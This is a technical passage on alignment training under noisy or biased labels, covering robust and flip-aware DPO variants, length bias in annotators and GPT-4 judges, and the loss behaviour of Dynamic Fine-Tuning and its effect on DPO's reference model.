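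Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority's view as the truth and minority views as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, but not for matters of opinion. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that ordinary DPO favours the majority preference in the training population and performs badly when users come from a different population. Its versions of DPO optimise over a range of possible preference models instead of down-weighting the pairs that fit worst.

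A developer who suspects that annotators err in a particular way can model the error. According to Luo and colleagues, FA-DPO predicts the chance that a preference label was flipped from chosen features of the pair, which could include the difference in length, and is consistent if that model of the flips is right. The developer cannot confirm the model from the recorded choices alone, because a preference for long answers and an error in favour of long answers produce the same data. The developer could get the missing information by asking annotators to compare answers of equal length, or by having experts check pairs in which the shorter answer looks better.

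Automatic judges make the problem harder to detect. In these dialogue experiments, GPT-4 or a reward model determined the win rates. If the judge scores longer responses higher, as the annotators do, a model that has learned to favor length would get a higher win rate for it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce example answers one token at a time. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is now the probability of that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method from 2025, multiplies each token's loss by p and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of −log p is −1/p times the gradient of p, so multiplying by p leaves minus the gradient of p. This is the gradient of 1 − p, which is half the absolute error. Multiplying by p^q instead gives the gradient of generalised cross-entropy.

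The method therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as absolute error. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the gradient on its own score has a size of 0.001 instead of almost 1. This should help when the pretrained model already predicts text on the subject well, because most tokens to which it assigns a low probability are then typing errors, odd phrasings or mistakes.

Absolute error should hurt fine-tuning when the examples contain information that is new to the model. The name of a recent product or the syntax of an unfamiliar file format may also start at a probability of 0.001. With only two possible tokens and plain gradient steps, raising that probability to 0.5 would take about 130 times as long as under cross-entropy. Training with absolute error started slowly on CIFAR-100 for the same reason.

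Weighting each token by its probability also reduces the weight of a fluent answer based on a false premise mainly where the premise first appears. Suppose an example names the wrong city as a country's capital and then describes that city correctly. The model may give the city's name a probability of 0.05, so the name has little effect on training. But the tokens after it are plausible given the name, so they keep most of their weight.

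Absolute error favours the most common label, so a flexible model trained with it also loses variety where good answers differ. If 60% of the examples open with a direct answer and 40% open by asking what the user needs, the model will always open with a direct answer.

Bad examples in this stage also affect the next one, because the fine-tuned model becomes DPO's reference. Wu and colleagues added low-quality texts to the supervised stage and left the preference pairs unchanged. On film reviews, the model trained on the worse examples got lower rewards when it stayed close to its reference, and matched the other model's rewards only at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10. On HH, the best β fell as the share of bad examples rose. A smaller β lets the model move further from an unreliable reference, but also makes it respond more strongly to every preference, including the wrong ones.
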